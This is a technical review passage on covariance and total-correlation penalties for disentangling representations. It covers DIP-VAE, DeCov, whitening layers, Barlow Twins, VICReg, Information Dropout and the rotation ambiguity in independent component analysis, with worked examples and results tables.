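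The two objectives differ only in their diagonal terms. DIP-VAE-I encourages every unit to encode something by pushing its mean to vary across the data. DIP-VAE-II allows a unit's mean to stay constant if its noise has variance 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are more units than concepts, because DIP-VAE-I may then split a concept across several units so that all of them are used. They expect DIP-VAE-I to suit data with many concepts, such as photographs. Yeats, Liu and Li (2023), in *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, left DIP-VAE-I out of their comparison because that variant implicitly assumes that the designer knows how many concepts there are.

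### SAP and the first results

Kumar and colleagues scored their codes with the metric of Higgins and colleagues and with a new one, *separated attribute predictability* (SAP). They computed SAP by predicting each concept from the mean of each unit alone. For a continuous concept, a unit's score is R², the squared correlation between unit and concept. For a discrete concept, it is the balanced accuracy of a classifier that applies thresholds to the unit. Units whose means barely vary score 0. SAP is the difference between the best and second-best units' scores for each concept, averaged over concepts.

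SAP is the mutual information gap (MIG) with predictability in place of information. Like MIG, it does not directly penalise a unit for encoding several concepts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to matter mainly when the concepts are correlated. They are right for continuous concepts, since one unit's R² values with several uncorrelated concepts cannot add up to more than 1. The unit 10a + b, which had a perfect MIG, has an R² of 0.99 with a and 0.01 with b, so its SAP is only 0.5. The drawback is that R² measures only linear relations.

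Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on 2D Shapes, CelebA (202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with attributes such as blond hair) and silhouettes of 809 chair models. They judged the chair results by eye. The baselines were an ordinary VAE and β-VAEs. In the table, the weak β-VAE has β = 4 on both datasets, and the strong one has β = 60 on 2D Shapes and 32 on CelebA. DIP-VAE-I has λod = 10 on 2D Shapes and 2 on CelebA. The weak DIP-VAE-II has λod = 5 on 2D Shapes and 1 on CelebA, and the strong one has 500 and 80. The CelebA SAP scores must be percentages, since SAP cannot exceed 1.

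| Method | 2D Shapes, Higgins metric (%) | 2D Shapes, SAP | 2D Shapes, reconstruction error | CelebA, SAP (%) | CelebA, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 | 0.35 | 0.0876 |
| β-VAE, weak | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 | 0.48 | 0.0937 |
| β-VAE, strong | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 | 3.72 | 0.1572 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 | 3.69 | 0.0904 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weak | 95.3 | 0.22 | 0.0023 | 2.94 | 0.0884 |
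| DIP-VAE-II, strong | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 | 3.93 | 0.1477 |

DIP-VAE-I has the highest Higgins score on 2D Shapes, and its reconstructions are almost as good as the ordinary VAE's. But when Kumar and colleagues varied one unit at a time and looked at the decoder's images, the units of the β-VAE with a large β seemed better separated, though its images were hazy blobs. SAP scores match this visual judgment, which was their main argument for using SAP.

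The DIP-VAE paper also claims that DIP-VAE, unlike β-VAE, creates no extra conflict between separation and reconstruction. The results for DIP-VAE-I on faces support this, but those for DIP-VAE-II on 2D Shapes do not. With a strong penalty, DIP-VAE-II nearly matches the SAP score of a strongly penalized β-VAE with 30% less reconstruction error, but that error is still more than four times the ordinary VAE's. DIP-VAE-II also had a penalty on third moments in this experiment, so its score may not be due to the covariance penalty alone. On CelebA, the best unit for an attribute typically predicted it only a few percentage points better than the second-best unit, whatever the method.

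Later comparisons have been less favourable. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, trained each model with ten seeds and six units. On 3D Shapes, the average MIG was 0.40 for β-TCVAE, 0.24 for DIP-VAE-II, 0.13 for an ordinary VAE and 0.06 for DIP-VAE-I. Surplus units cannot explain DIP-VAE-I's low score, because 3D Shapes has six concepts. Saha and colleagues then used the true labels to find the best direction in the code for each concept, and measured MIG along those directions instead. DIP-VAE-I's score rose to 0.23, so the code had separated the concepts to some extent, but along directions that did not match the units. A covariance penalty cannot correct this, because rotating uncorrelated units of equal variance leaves them uncorrelated with equal variance. Misalignment is only a partial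 explanation, though. A similarly adapted FactorVAE metric did not raise DIP-VAE-I's score on 3D Shapes, and on dSprites the adapted MIG was no higher than the ordinary one.

Yeats and colleagues found that DIP-VAE-II did worst on average on simulated particle-accelerator signals, which vary in two concepts, and tended to do worse than the other methods on dSprites. The penalty also needs tuning. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses DIP-VAE-II as a baseline and sets λod separately for each data set, from 0.01 for football statistics to 5 for gene-expression data, whereas Roy and colleagues list a single setting of 10.

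### Dependence beyond covariance

Decorrelation makes jointly Gaussian units independent, but pooled codes need not be Gaussian.

Colour gives a natural example of units that are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, because hues form a circle. Suppose that θ is the angle of a hue, spread evenly around the circle, and that two units encode it as

m₁ = √2 cos θ and m₂ = √2 sin θ.

Each unit has variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so DIP-VAE-I's penalty is zero. Yet m₁² + m₂² is always 2, so either unit determines the other up to its sign. The third moments are also zero, so Kumar and colleagues' extra penalty would not help. The dependence first appears in the fourth moments, where the average of m₁²m₂² is 0.5 but would be 1 if the units were independent.

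Trained networks have learned something similar. In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) trained DIP-VAE-I on 3D Shapes and plotted its units against one another. Two units both encoded the hue of the wall, each covering a different range of hues, and another two did the same for the floor. The units in each pair had very low correlation because their plot was roughly symmetric about its centre, but they were clearly dependent. SAP largely missed this sharing in one such model because it uses R², which captures only linear relationships. Mutual information showed that several concepts each had two informative units.

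### Sampled codes and mean codes

The TC penalties in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE constrain the sampled codes, as does DIP-VAE-II. After training, however, people usually drop the noise and treat the encoder's means as the units, and these means can be dependent even when the samples are independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, measured the difference in a study of more than 14,000 models, which also found that random seeds and penalty weights mattered more than the choice of method. They encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a Gaussian to the codes and computed its total correlation,

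TC = −½ ln det R,

where R is the matrix of correlations between units. With two units this is the earlier formula, −½ ln(1 − ρ²). They applied it once to sampled codes and once to means. The formula reflects only linear dependence, so a high value is good evidence that units are dependent but a low value does not show that they are independent.

For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularization lowered the TC of the sampled codes on every data set and substantially raised the TC of the means. FactorVAE's sampled TC was mostly low at every strength, and the TC of its means also rose, though less. DIP-VAE-I kept the TC of the means consistently low, which is almost guaranteed because its penalty and the measurement use the same covariance matrix. Locatello and colleagues also measured the average mutual information between units, which includes nonlinear dependence, and found that it increased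 with the strength of DIP-VAE-I's penalty. DIP-VAE-II had nearly uncorrelated means on some data sets, such as 3D Shapes, but not on others, including dSprites.

A two-unit example from Cheng and colleagues shows how noise can hide the dependence. Suppose m₁ has variance 1 and m₂ is one-tenth of m₁, with variance 0.01. The means are perfectly correlated and their TC is infinite. Now suppose the encoder adds noise of variance 0.01 to the first unit and 1 to the second. Both sampled units then have variance 1.01 and their covariance is still 0.1, so their correlation is only 0.099 and their TC is about 0.005 nats. Anyone who uses the means instead of the samples avoids this noise and can recover the second unit exactly from the first.

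Cheng and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian means. If the encoder's noise stays between two fixed positive levels, the TC of the sampled codes has an upper bound that holds however large the TC of the means becomes. Yeats and colleagues suggest that the means instead have high TC because TC penalties require a model of the units' joint distribution, which is hard to learn in many dimensions. They propose penalising another measure of dependence, *dual total correlation*, whose gradient needs only the distribution of each unit given the others. Better estimation may well help, but it cannot fully solve the problem, because the sampled TC in the two-unit example is low even when computed exactly.

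The same example shows why the two DIP-VAEs behave differently. DIP-VAE-II's penalty on this pair is only about 0.02 times λod, because the faint unit has a small covariance with the other units and noise makes up its missing variance. DIP-VAE-I adds about 0.98 times λd because the second mean varies too little. To remove that penalty, the encoder has to scale the mean up, which also increases its covariance with the first mean, and the off-diagonal term penalizes that covariance. DIP-VAE-I therefore avoids the problem, at least for linear dependence.

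How much this matters depends on which units are correlated. Bonheme and Grzes (*Be More Active!*, 2021) distinguished *active* units, which the decoder uses, from *passive* ones, which have collapsed to the prior. In models released by Locatello and colleagues, they traced the difference between mean and sampled codes mostly to passive units, whose means were highly correlated with those of other units. Active units were equally well separated in both kinds of code. Stronger regularization tends to make more units passive, which would explain why the TC of the means rises with it. β-TCVAE's estimator may add to this tendency. Cheng and colleagues calculate that when the units are nearly independent, making one passive lowers the estimated TC by roughly the logarithm of the batch size.

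So the high TC of the means does not show that the useful units are mixed. But passive units can mislead anyone who ignores their scale. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, tested 180 models and found that they could still decode several concepts from collapsed units after correcting for scale. A passive unit that copies an active one can also lower a disentanglement score. In the two-unit example, both means carry the same information, so the MIG is zero for any concept they encode, even though only one unit has a usable signal. Discarding passive units before interpreting the rest is a sensible precaution. The most common test counts a unit as active if the variance of its mean is above 0.01, and the faint copy in the example just fails it.

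### Penalising the noise

Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to make the sampled codes resemble the means. Their RTC-VAE keeps the TC penalty and adds

η Σᵢ E[sᵢ²],

the encoder's average noise variance, summed over units and multiplied by a weight η. During training, they raise η by a fifth whenever the sum exceeds 0.04 and set it to zero when the sum falls below 0.01, so that the noise becomes small without vanishing. With so little noise, a low TC for the sampled codes requires a low TC for the means. On dSprites the two values became almost equal, and the TC of the means was much lower than in FactorVAE. These measurements again use the Gaussian formula, but plots of pairs of units on 3D Shapes also looked close to independent.

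The units still did not match the concepts one to one. In one RTC-VAE trained on 3D Shapes, a single unit encoded orientation, with an R² of 0.97. Two others shared the hue of an object, with R² values of 0.23 and 0.17, although the correlation between the two units was only 0.017. Cheng and colleagues call this *factor disintegration*. A likely reason is that the limit on noise rules out passive units, so with ten units and six concepts, the surplus units have to encode something. Kumar and colleagues foresaw the same problem for DIP-VAE-I. Across the models that Cheng and colleagues trained on dSprites and on images of cars, the TC of the means did not correlate strongly with SAP.

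## Decorrelating hidden activations in supervised networks

DIP-VAE penalizes covariance between the latent variables of an autoencoder. Two years earlier, Cogswell and colleagues had applied much the same penalty, which they called DeCov, to the hidden neurons of image classifiers. They wanted to reduce overfitting, which is when a network does much better on its training examples than on new ones. They had noticed that among classifiers trained on varying amounts of data from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), those that overfitted less also had less covariance between their neurons. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, also lowered both overfitting and covariance. Cogswell and colleagues wanted to know whether lowering the covariance directly would reduce overfitting.

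### The DeCov penalty

Let hᵢⁿ be the activation of neuron i on example n in a batch of N examples, and μᵢ its average over the batch. The covariance of neurons i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (hᵢⁿ − μᵢ)(hⱼⁿ − μⱼ),

and the DeCov penalty is half the sum of the squared off-diagonal covariances:

L = ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The sum counts every pair twice, and the factor of one half corrects for this. The penalty omits the diagonal entries, the neurons' variances, because there is no reason to make them small. Training minimizes the classification loss plus L times a weight.

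To find the gradient, consider a small change in hₐᵐ, the activation of neuron a on example m. Only the covariances that involve a can change, and Cₐⱼ changes at the rate (hⱼᵐ − μⱼ)/N. (The average μₐ moves too, but this has no effect because the deviations of neuron j sum to zero over the batch.) Each pair's squared covariance then changes at 2Cₐⱼ times that rate, so

∂L/∂hₐᵐ = (2/N) Σⱼ≠ₐ Cₐⱼ (hⱼᵐ − μⱼ).

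Cogswell and colleagues give the gradient a factor of 1/N instead of 2/N, an error that changing the penalty's weight can offset. They call hⱼᵐ − μⱼ the "importance" of neuron j for example m, so the gradient is a sum of covariance times importance. If neurons a and j tend to rise together and j is far above its average on some image, the penalty pushes a's activation down on that image. If j is close to its average, it has almost no influence on a. In their example, a neuron for cats' ears should be near its average on images without cats, so it hardly affects other specialized neurons on those images.

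This also makes DeCov weak for sparse concepts. Suppose two neurons are exact copies, both 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the concept. The squared covariance is 0.0625 if p is one half, but only about 0.0001 if p is 0.01. The penalty is more than 600 times smaller for the rare concept, although the duplication is just as complete. A penalty on correlations would be the same in both cases.

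The penalty is zero if every neuron is constant. The classification loss prevents this, because a constant hidden layer would force the classifier to give the same answer for every image. But it does not prevent the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations. In a layer of linear or ReLU neurons, halving all the activations and doubling the outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but reduces each covariance to a quarter and L to a sixteenth. A penalty on large weights, which Cogswell and colleagues also used, discourages this but does not rule it out.

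### Effects on overfitting

In the most carefully designed experiment, Cogswell and colleagues trained a network to name two handwritten MNIST digits shown side by side. They applied DeCov to a layer of 500 neurons used for both answers. In training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, while any other left digit could come with any right digit. The test pairs did not follow this rule, so the clue that the left digit gave about the right one in training became misleading.

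The table gives test accuracy in percent for this and their other classification experiments, with the gap between training and test accuracy in brackets. The ImageNet row uses validation images. Network in Network is the architecture.

| Data | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pairs, left digit | 97.94 (2.05) | 98.45 (1.54) | 98.74 (1.25) | 98.59 (1.38) |
| MNIST pairs, right digit | 96.75 (3.25) | 97.39 (2.61) | 97.99 (2.00) | 97.81 (2.18) |
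| CIFAR-10, small network | 75.24 (24.77) | 77.45 (21.65) | 79.72 (9.06) | 79.75 (8.04) |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 77.38 (22.62) | 79.93 (20.07) | 81.63 (16.52) | 81.68 (15.08) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52 (61.25) | 43.55 (43.80) | 40.34 (37.58) | 45.10 (27.43) |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.67 (13.01) | 58.95 (12.37) | 58.85 (9.48) | 59.08 (9.20) |

DeCov beat Dropout by about 0.6 points on the right digit and 0.3 on the left, as one would expect if DeCov weakened the misleading clue. Tuning the ordinary weight penalty did not have this effect and reached at most 96.21% accuracy on the right digit.

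DeCov narrowed the gap between training and held-out accuracy in every experiment, but a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a much better classifier. In one ImageNet classifier, DeCov alone reduced the gap by 3.5 points, almost entirely by lowering training accuracy. In AlexNet, another ImageNet classifier, Dropout alone usually gave the best validation accuracy, a couple of points above DeCov alone on larger images. Adding DeCov to networks already trained with Dropout left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower.

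None of these experiments measured whether a neuron stood for one concept. The paired-digit experiment came closest, since a neuron that mixes evidence about both digits could carry the misleading clue. But a network can have mixed neurons and cancel the unwanted part in its output weights, so accuracy alone does not show whether its neurons are mixed. Cogswell and colleagues could have counted how many of the 500 neurons responded to only one digit, but they reported no such count.

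One DeCov experiment looked at individual neurons in an autoencoder with 256 hidden ReLU neurons, trained on single digits. Each neuron's incoming weights were displayed as an image, and the images were compared by eye. DeCov and Dropout produced visibly different weights, and DeCov gave the lowest reconstruction error. The images also depended on the initial weights. Without either method, the network's weights looked like noise with one initialization and showed faint outlines of digits with another.

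The small CIFAR-10 network would have been a poor place to look for single-concept neurons. DeCov acted on 64 units with no activation function, so the output layer could undo any invertible linear map of them. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that in this situation the classifier's computation gives no special meaning to single units. DeCov favors uncorrelated axes, but the penalty does not depend on whether those axes correspond to concepts.

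### Whitening layers

A designer can also build decorrelation into the network instead of adding a penalty. Batch normalization, a common layer, shifts and scales each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1 within the batch. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, extended it to whitening, which also makes every covariance zero. If x is the vector of activations, μ its average and Σ its covariance matrix, the layer returns

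Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

The inverse square root of a matrix is not unique, because whitened activations stay white after any rotation. Huang and colleagues found that the choice strongly affects training. *PCA whitening* rotates the activations onto their principal axes, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, and rescales each to variance 1. It usually orders the axes by variance, so two axes with similar variances can swap places from one batch to the next. The next layer then receives one neuron's values in place of another's, which Huang and colleagues call *stochastic axis swapping*. A four-layer network with PCA whitening did about as well on MNIST as random guessing.

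Their solution was *ZCA whitening*, which rotates the rescaled activations back towards the original axes. If the columns of D are the principal axes and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances, then

PCA: Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (x − μ), and ZCA: D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (x − μ).

Among whitening transformations, ZCA changes the activations least. This helps training, but it also means that the layer has no tendency to separate mixed concepts. Take the units a + b and a − b again, where a and b are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance ½. The units are already white, so ZCA leaves them exactly as they are. (A later method, Concept Whitening, uses labelled examples to choose the rotation.)

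A batch is often too small to estimate a large covariance matrix well. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the neurons into groups, usually of 16, and whitened within each group, so neurons in different groups can still be correlated. A network with 128 neurons per layer trained noticeably faster with groups of 16 than with either full whitening or no decorrelation. The whitening layer also usually comes before the activation function, and ReLUs can produce correlated outputs from uncorrelated inputs.

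The benefits were again in training and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whitening reduced test error by 0.38 to 1.44 percentage points relative to batch normalization in four configurations of one architecture. Adding a single whitening layer to a 56-layer residual network (one with connections that skip layers) cut the error from 7.21% to 6.49%. On ImageNet, the error of a 50-layer residual network fell from 24.87% to 24.29%. Huang and colleagues remark that penalties such as DeCov often slow training, probably because the network only becomes decorrelated late in training.

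Exact whitening takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) avoids computing the transformation by optimizing decorrelation alongside the task at every layer. It also describes an older approach by Desjardins and colleagues, who whitened each layer periodically and adjusted its weights to keep the network's output the same. Because whitening can leave the output unchanged, decorrelation reveals little about what the network computes.

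### Self-supervised training and the variance term

Covariance penalties became much more popular in *self-supervised* learning, which trains a network without labels. The methods that use them train the network to give similar representations to two distorted versions of an image, such as different crops. The network could do this perfectly by returning the same vector for every image, a failure called *collapse*. In DeCov, the classification loss rules out this constant solution.

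Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, a method named after Barlow, prevent collapse with correlations. Let Cᵢⱼ now be the correlation, over a batch, between unit i on one version of the images and unit j on the other. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The first sum makes each unit respond similarly to both versions, and the second decorrelates different units. Shrinking the activations doesn't reduce the penalty, because correlations don't depend on scale.

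After training, Zbontar and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the network's representations. Accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with the first sum alone, and 0.1%, or chance level, with the decorrelation term alone. Decorrelation is useful here when combined with an objective that keeps information about the images, much as it needs a reconstruction objective in an autoencoder.

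Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, use covariances within each set of representations, as DeCov does, and prevent collapse with a separate variance term. Their loss has three parts:

- the average squared distance between the representations of the two versions;
- the squared off-diagonal covariances, summed and divided by the number of units d;
- a variance term, (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε)), where ε is a small constant for numerical stability.

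The variance term penalizes a unit when its standard deviation falls below about 1. It uses the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance vanishes as a unit becomes constant, which is when the penalty is most needed. With neither regularizer, training collapsed. The variance term alone gave 57.5% accuracy on ImageNet after 100 passes through the data, and adding the covariance term raised this to 68.6%.

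These scores don't measure single units, because a linear classifier can combine units freely. Both methods pass the network's 2,048 outputs through a second network, the *projector* (or expander), and apply the penalty to its 8,192 outputs. After training, researchers discard the projector and use the 2,048 outputs, which the penalty wasn't applied to.

The projector may nevertheless make the penalty stricter. Bardes and colleagues expected that decorrelating nonlinear functions of the representation would reduce dependence as well as correlation. In the earlier example, one unit is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other is its square. Their covariance is zero, but the square of the first has a covariance of 2/9 with the second. A covariance penalty applied after a projector that computes squares would therefore penalize this dependence.

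In *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) proved that minimizing the covariances of a projector's outputs makes each pair of its inputs independent if the projector is wide, nonlinear and has fixed random weights. With a linear projector, it only decorrelates them. The theorem does not strictly cover learned projectors, which most methods use, but Mialon and colleagues argue that the learned weights stay close enough to their random starting values for the result to carry over. In their experiments with VICReg, random projectors generally left less pairwise dependence than learned ones.

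Pairwise independence is weaker than zero total correlation, as the exclusive-or example showed. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) therefore extends Barlow Twins to redundancies among more than two units. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) instead adapts VICReg to make the representation more Gaussian, so that decorrelation comes closer to independence.

In *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023) brought VICReg's variance and covariance terms back to supervised networks. Their method, VCReg, is close to DeCov with an added variance term, which keeps the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations. They apply it after every block. In a convolutional network, where each neuron has a value at every image position, they treat the positions as separate examples to keep the covariance matrix manageable.

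Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet, then fitted linear classifiers to their representations of eight other data sets. With a ResNet-50 network, average accuracy was 62.3% without a penalty, 62.8% with DeCov and 68.0% with VCReg. The gains were about one point in two newer architectures. The comparison with DeCov does not isolate the effect of the variance term, because the methods also differed in other ways, including how the researchers chose their settings.

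They also write that regularizing the intermediate layers leads to "enhanced model interpretability", but they don't test individual neurons. Their evidence concerns accuracy and properties such as sensitivity to noise. A limited arXiv search found no study that measured whether a decorrelation penalty made an image classifier's neurons more interpretable. *Network Dissection* (2017) did measure the interpretability of individual units, but with Dropout and batch normalization rather than a decorrelation penalty. Experiments with decorrelation in language models came later.

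### Total correlation of deterministic neurons

Total correlation (TC) is hard to use in place of covariance in these networks because a neuron in an ordinary classifier is deterministic, always giving the same activation for the same input. FactorVAE penalizes the TC of a VAE's latent variables, but those variables have noise, which keeps their TC finite.

The two units that encode a hue as √2 cos θ and √2 sin θ have zero covariance but infinite TC. Their values always lie on a circle. If the units were independent, with the same individual distributions, their values would spread over a square and would land exactly on the circle with probability zero. TC is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution from this independent one, and a KL divergence is infinite when the first distribution puts probability on a set to which the second gives none.

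Total correlation (TC) is also infinite whenever a layer has more continuous units than independent quantities feeding it. For example, the 8,192 projector outputs in Barlow Twins are functions of 2,048 numbers, so they lie on a surface of at most 2,048 dimensions in an 8,192-dimensional space. If each output varies continuously, their TC is infinite, however small the Barlow Twins loss becomes.

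Information theorists have studied a closely related problem, measuring how much information a layer carries about its input. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) proves that this quantity is infinite when a continuous representation is a deterministic function of a continuous input. *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (2018) explains that it is constant when the input is discrete.

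TC has the same defect on a finite training set. Suppose that each of n neurons has a different value for each of N images. Then every neuron alone identifies the image and has entropy ln N, and so does the whole layer, which gives

TC = n ln N − ln N = (n − 1) ln N.

For 64 neurons and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is about 682 nats. The value is the same whatever the neurons represent, so it provides no gradient for training.

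Grouping activations into bins gives a more informative number, but that number depends on the choice of bins. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that estimating the information between input and layer is ill-posed in deterministic networks, and that the estimates often reflect geometry and the choice of estimator. ReLU neurons are also often exactly zero, so the usual entropy formula for continuous variables doesn't apply to them. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) gives an entropy formula for total correlation that accounts for these zeros.

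The usual remedy is to add noise, which makes TC finite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron and reports that noise with a standard deviation below 0.1 barely changed the accuracy of small MNIST classifiers. But noise can hide dependence, as it does in a VAE. If two neurons have identical activations before the noise is added, with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1, their TC is 4.26 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and only 0.14 nats when it is 1.

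Another option is to keep the network deterministic and use a different kind of entropy, which *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) computes from the similarities between samples.

### Information Dropout

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, used total correlation (TC) in supervised training two years before FactorVAE. Their loss adds two penalties to the classification error, one on the information that a layer's activations z carry about the input x and one on the TC of z. They show that if both penalties have the same weight β, a single KL term can replace them. This term is like the one in a VAE, except that its prior is learned during training and is a product of separate distributions qᵢ, one for each neuron. As in a VAE, the term splits into information, TC and a dimension-wise part, which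 disappears if each qᵢ matches the distribution of its own neuron. Minimizing the KL term over both the network and the qᵢ therefore penalizes information and TC together, without estimating the joint distribution of the layer.

This requires multiplicative noise. The network computes an activation f(x) and multiplies it by a random number, whose spread α(x) it also computes for each input. If the random number can only be either zero or a fixed positive value, this is ordinary Dropout. For active ReLU neurons, the KL term becomes −log α(x) plus a constant, which penalizes low noise. This term doesn't compare neurons with each other, so it encourages independence indirectly, as in a β-VAE.

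Such a network may depart far from the premise that units keep all the information about the concepts. Achille and Soatto pasted MNIST digits over parts of CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a network to classify the photographs, and then trained a second classifier to read the digit from the network's representation. As β rose, the network classified photographs better, but the second classifier got worse at reading the digit. Discarding the digit is desirable for classifying photographs, but a network that does so cannot have a neuron that represents the digit.

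They tested independence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. As β increased, the TC of the final layer fell, and the test error fell with it until β became so large that the network lost information it needed. They estimated TC by applying the Gaussian formula, which reflects only linear dependence, to the logarithms of the activations. They left out the formula's factor of one half, which doubles the estimates without changing their order.

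Achille and Soatto describe the representation as increasingly disentangled based only on TC, without checking what the individual neurons responded to. Because β also controls the penalty on information, and therefore the noise, the lower TC may come partly from noisier neurons, as it does for the two identical neurons above.

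## Why independent units can still be mixtures

Independent units can mix concepts even in the ideal case where the concepts are independent, the network has exactly as many units as concepts, and the units together keep all the information about the concepts. This is because many mixtures of independent concepts are uncorrelated, and some are fully independent.

### Rotating the units

Put n uncorrelated concepts into a vector c and scale them so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance matrix is the identity, I. A rotation is a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, and the units z = Qc have covariance

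Q I Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I.

The rotated units are uncorrelated and have variance 1, just like the concepts, so a covariance penalty has the same value for both and cannot determine the rotation. With ten units, a linear map from concepts to units has 100 entries. The covariance matrix has 55 distinct entries, so fixing it leaves 45 numbers free, which is the number needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

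Total correlation (TC) is stricter, but it doesn't help if the concepts are Gaussian. The density of n independent Gaussian concepts with variance 1 is

p(c) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp( −½(c₁² + ⋯ + cₙ²) ),

which depends only on the distance of c from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so the rotated units have the same density and are fully independent. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this problem to factor analysis, an old statistical method that explains data as linear mixtures of hidden Gaussian variables and can recover those variables only up to a rotation. They find it curious that so many deep models, including VAEs, also assume Gaussian latent variables. A VAE whose aggregate posterior equals its Gaussian prior has no TC and no dimension-wise KL, and rotating its codes leaves both at zero.

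Sparse concepts are far from Gaussian, so TC can detect a rotation of them that covariance misses. Let a and b be independent concepts, each 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and let the two units be a + b and a − b.

| Concepts present | Probability | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| b only | 0.09 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |

The covariance of the units is Var(a) − Var(b), which is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. DeCov therefore accepts this mixture. But the units are clearly dependent, since a − b is 0 in 82% of inputs and never when a + b is 1. The first unit has an entropy of 0.758 bits and the second 0.860. Their joint entropy is that of the two concepts, 0.938 bits, because either pair determines the other. So

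TC = 0.758 + 0.860 − 0.938 = 0.68 bits.

If each unit carried one concept, TC would be zero, so a TC penalty prefers the separated units.

Training may still fail to find them. At almost any angle other than a multiple of 45 degrees, each unit takes four different values, one for each row of the table, and so determines both concepts. TC is therefore 0.938 bits at almost every angle, which leaves no gradient to train on. Adding a little noise to the units smooths TC as a function of angle, but also makes the 45-degree mixture a local minimum, because a small rotation in either direction separates values that coincided and raises TC from about 0.68 bits towards 0.94. With enough noise, this minimum disappears.

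### Linear mixtures of non-Gaussian concepts

*Independent component analysis* looks for a linear transformation that makes the components of a data vector as independent as possible. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presents it as an extension of principal component analysis, which imposes independence only up to second order, meaning that it makes the components uncorrelated. The basic model is x = As, where x is the data, s is a vector of independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Here the sources are the concepts and x is the activations of the units. Comon used a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s to show that the distribution of x alone determines A, apart from the order and scale of the sources.

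The result requires that at most one source be Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities, and with two sources it fits in a few lines. Whiten the data first, which leaves only a rotation by some unknown angle θ. The rotated units are

z₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ and z₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

If z₁ and z₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of z₁ plus a function of z₂, so differentiating it once with respect to each gives zero. Write f₁ and f₂ for the log densities of the two sources. The same derivative, worked out from the sources, is

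sin θ cos θ [ f₁″(s₁) − f₂″(s₂) ],

where the double prime means the second derivative. This must be zero for every s₁ and s₂. One possibility is that sin θ cos θ is zero, in which case θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and the units are the sources, perhaps swapped or with their signs flipped. The other is that f₁″ and f₂″ equal the same constant everywhere. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and only a Gaussian has one, so both sources are Gaussian.

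By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian, so a mixture of sources is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources are. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is zero for a Gaussian. It is 5.1 for a concept present with probability 0.1 and 2.6 for the mixtures a + b and a − b. One can therefore look for the sources by making the units as non-Gaussian as possible.

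Minimising TC amounts to the same thing once the data are white. Let J(zᵢ) be the entropy of a Gaussian with the variance of zᵢ, minus the entropy of zᵢ itself. J is zero for a Gaussian unit and positive for any other. Rotation doesn't change the joint entropy of continuous units, so for white units

TC(z) = constant − J(z₁) − ⋯ − J(zₙ).

Cardoso (2003) proves a more general version without the whitening step in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*. In this version, one term measures correlation and another measures non-Gaussianity, and a covariance penalty acts only on the correlation term.

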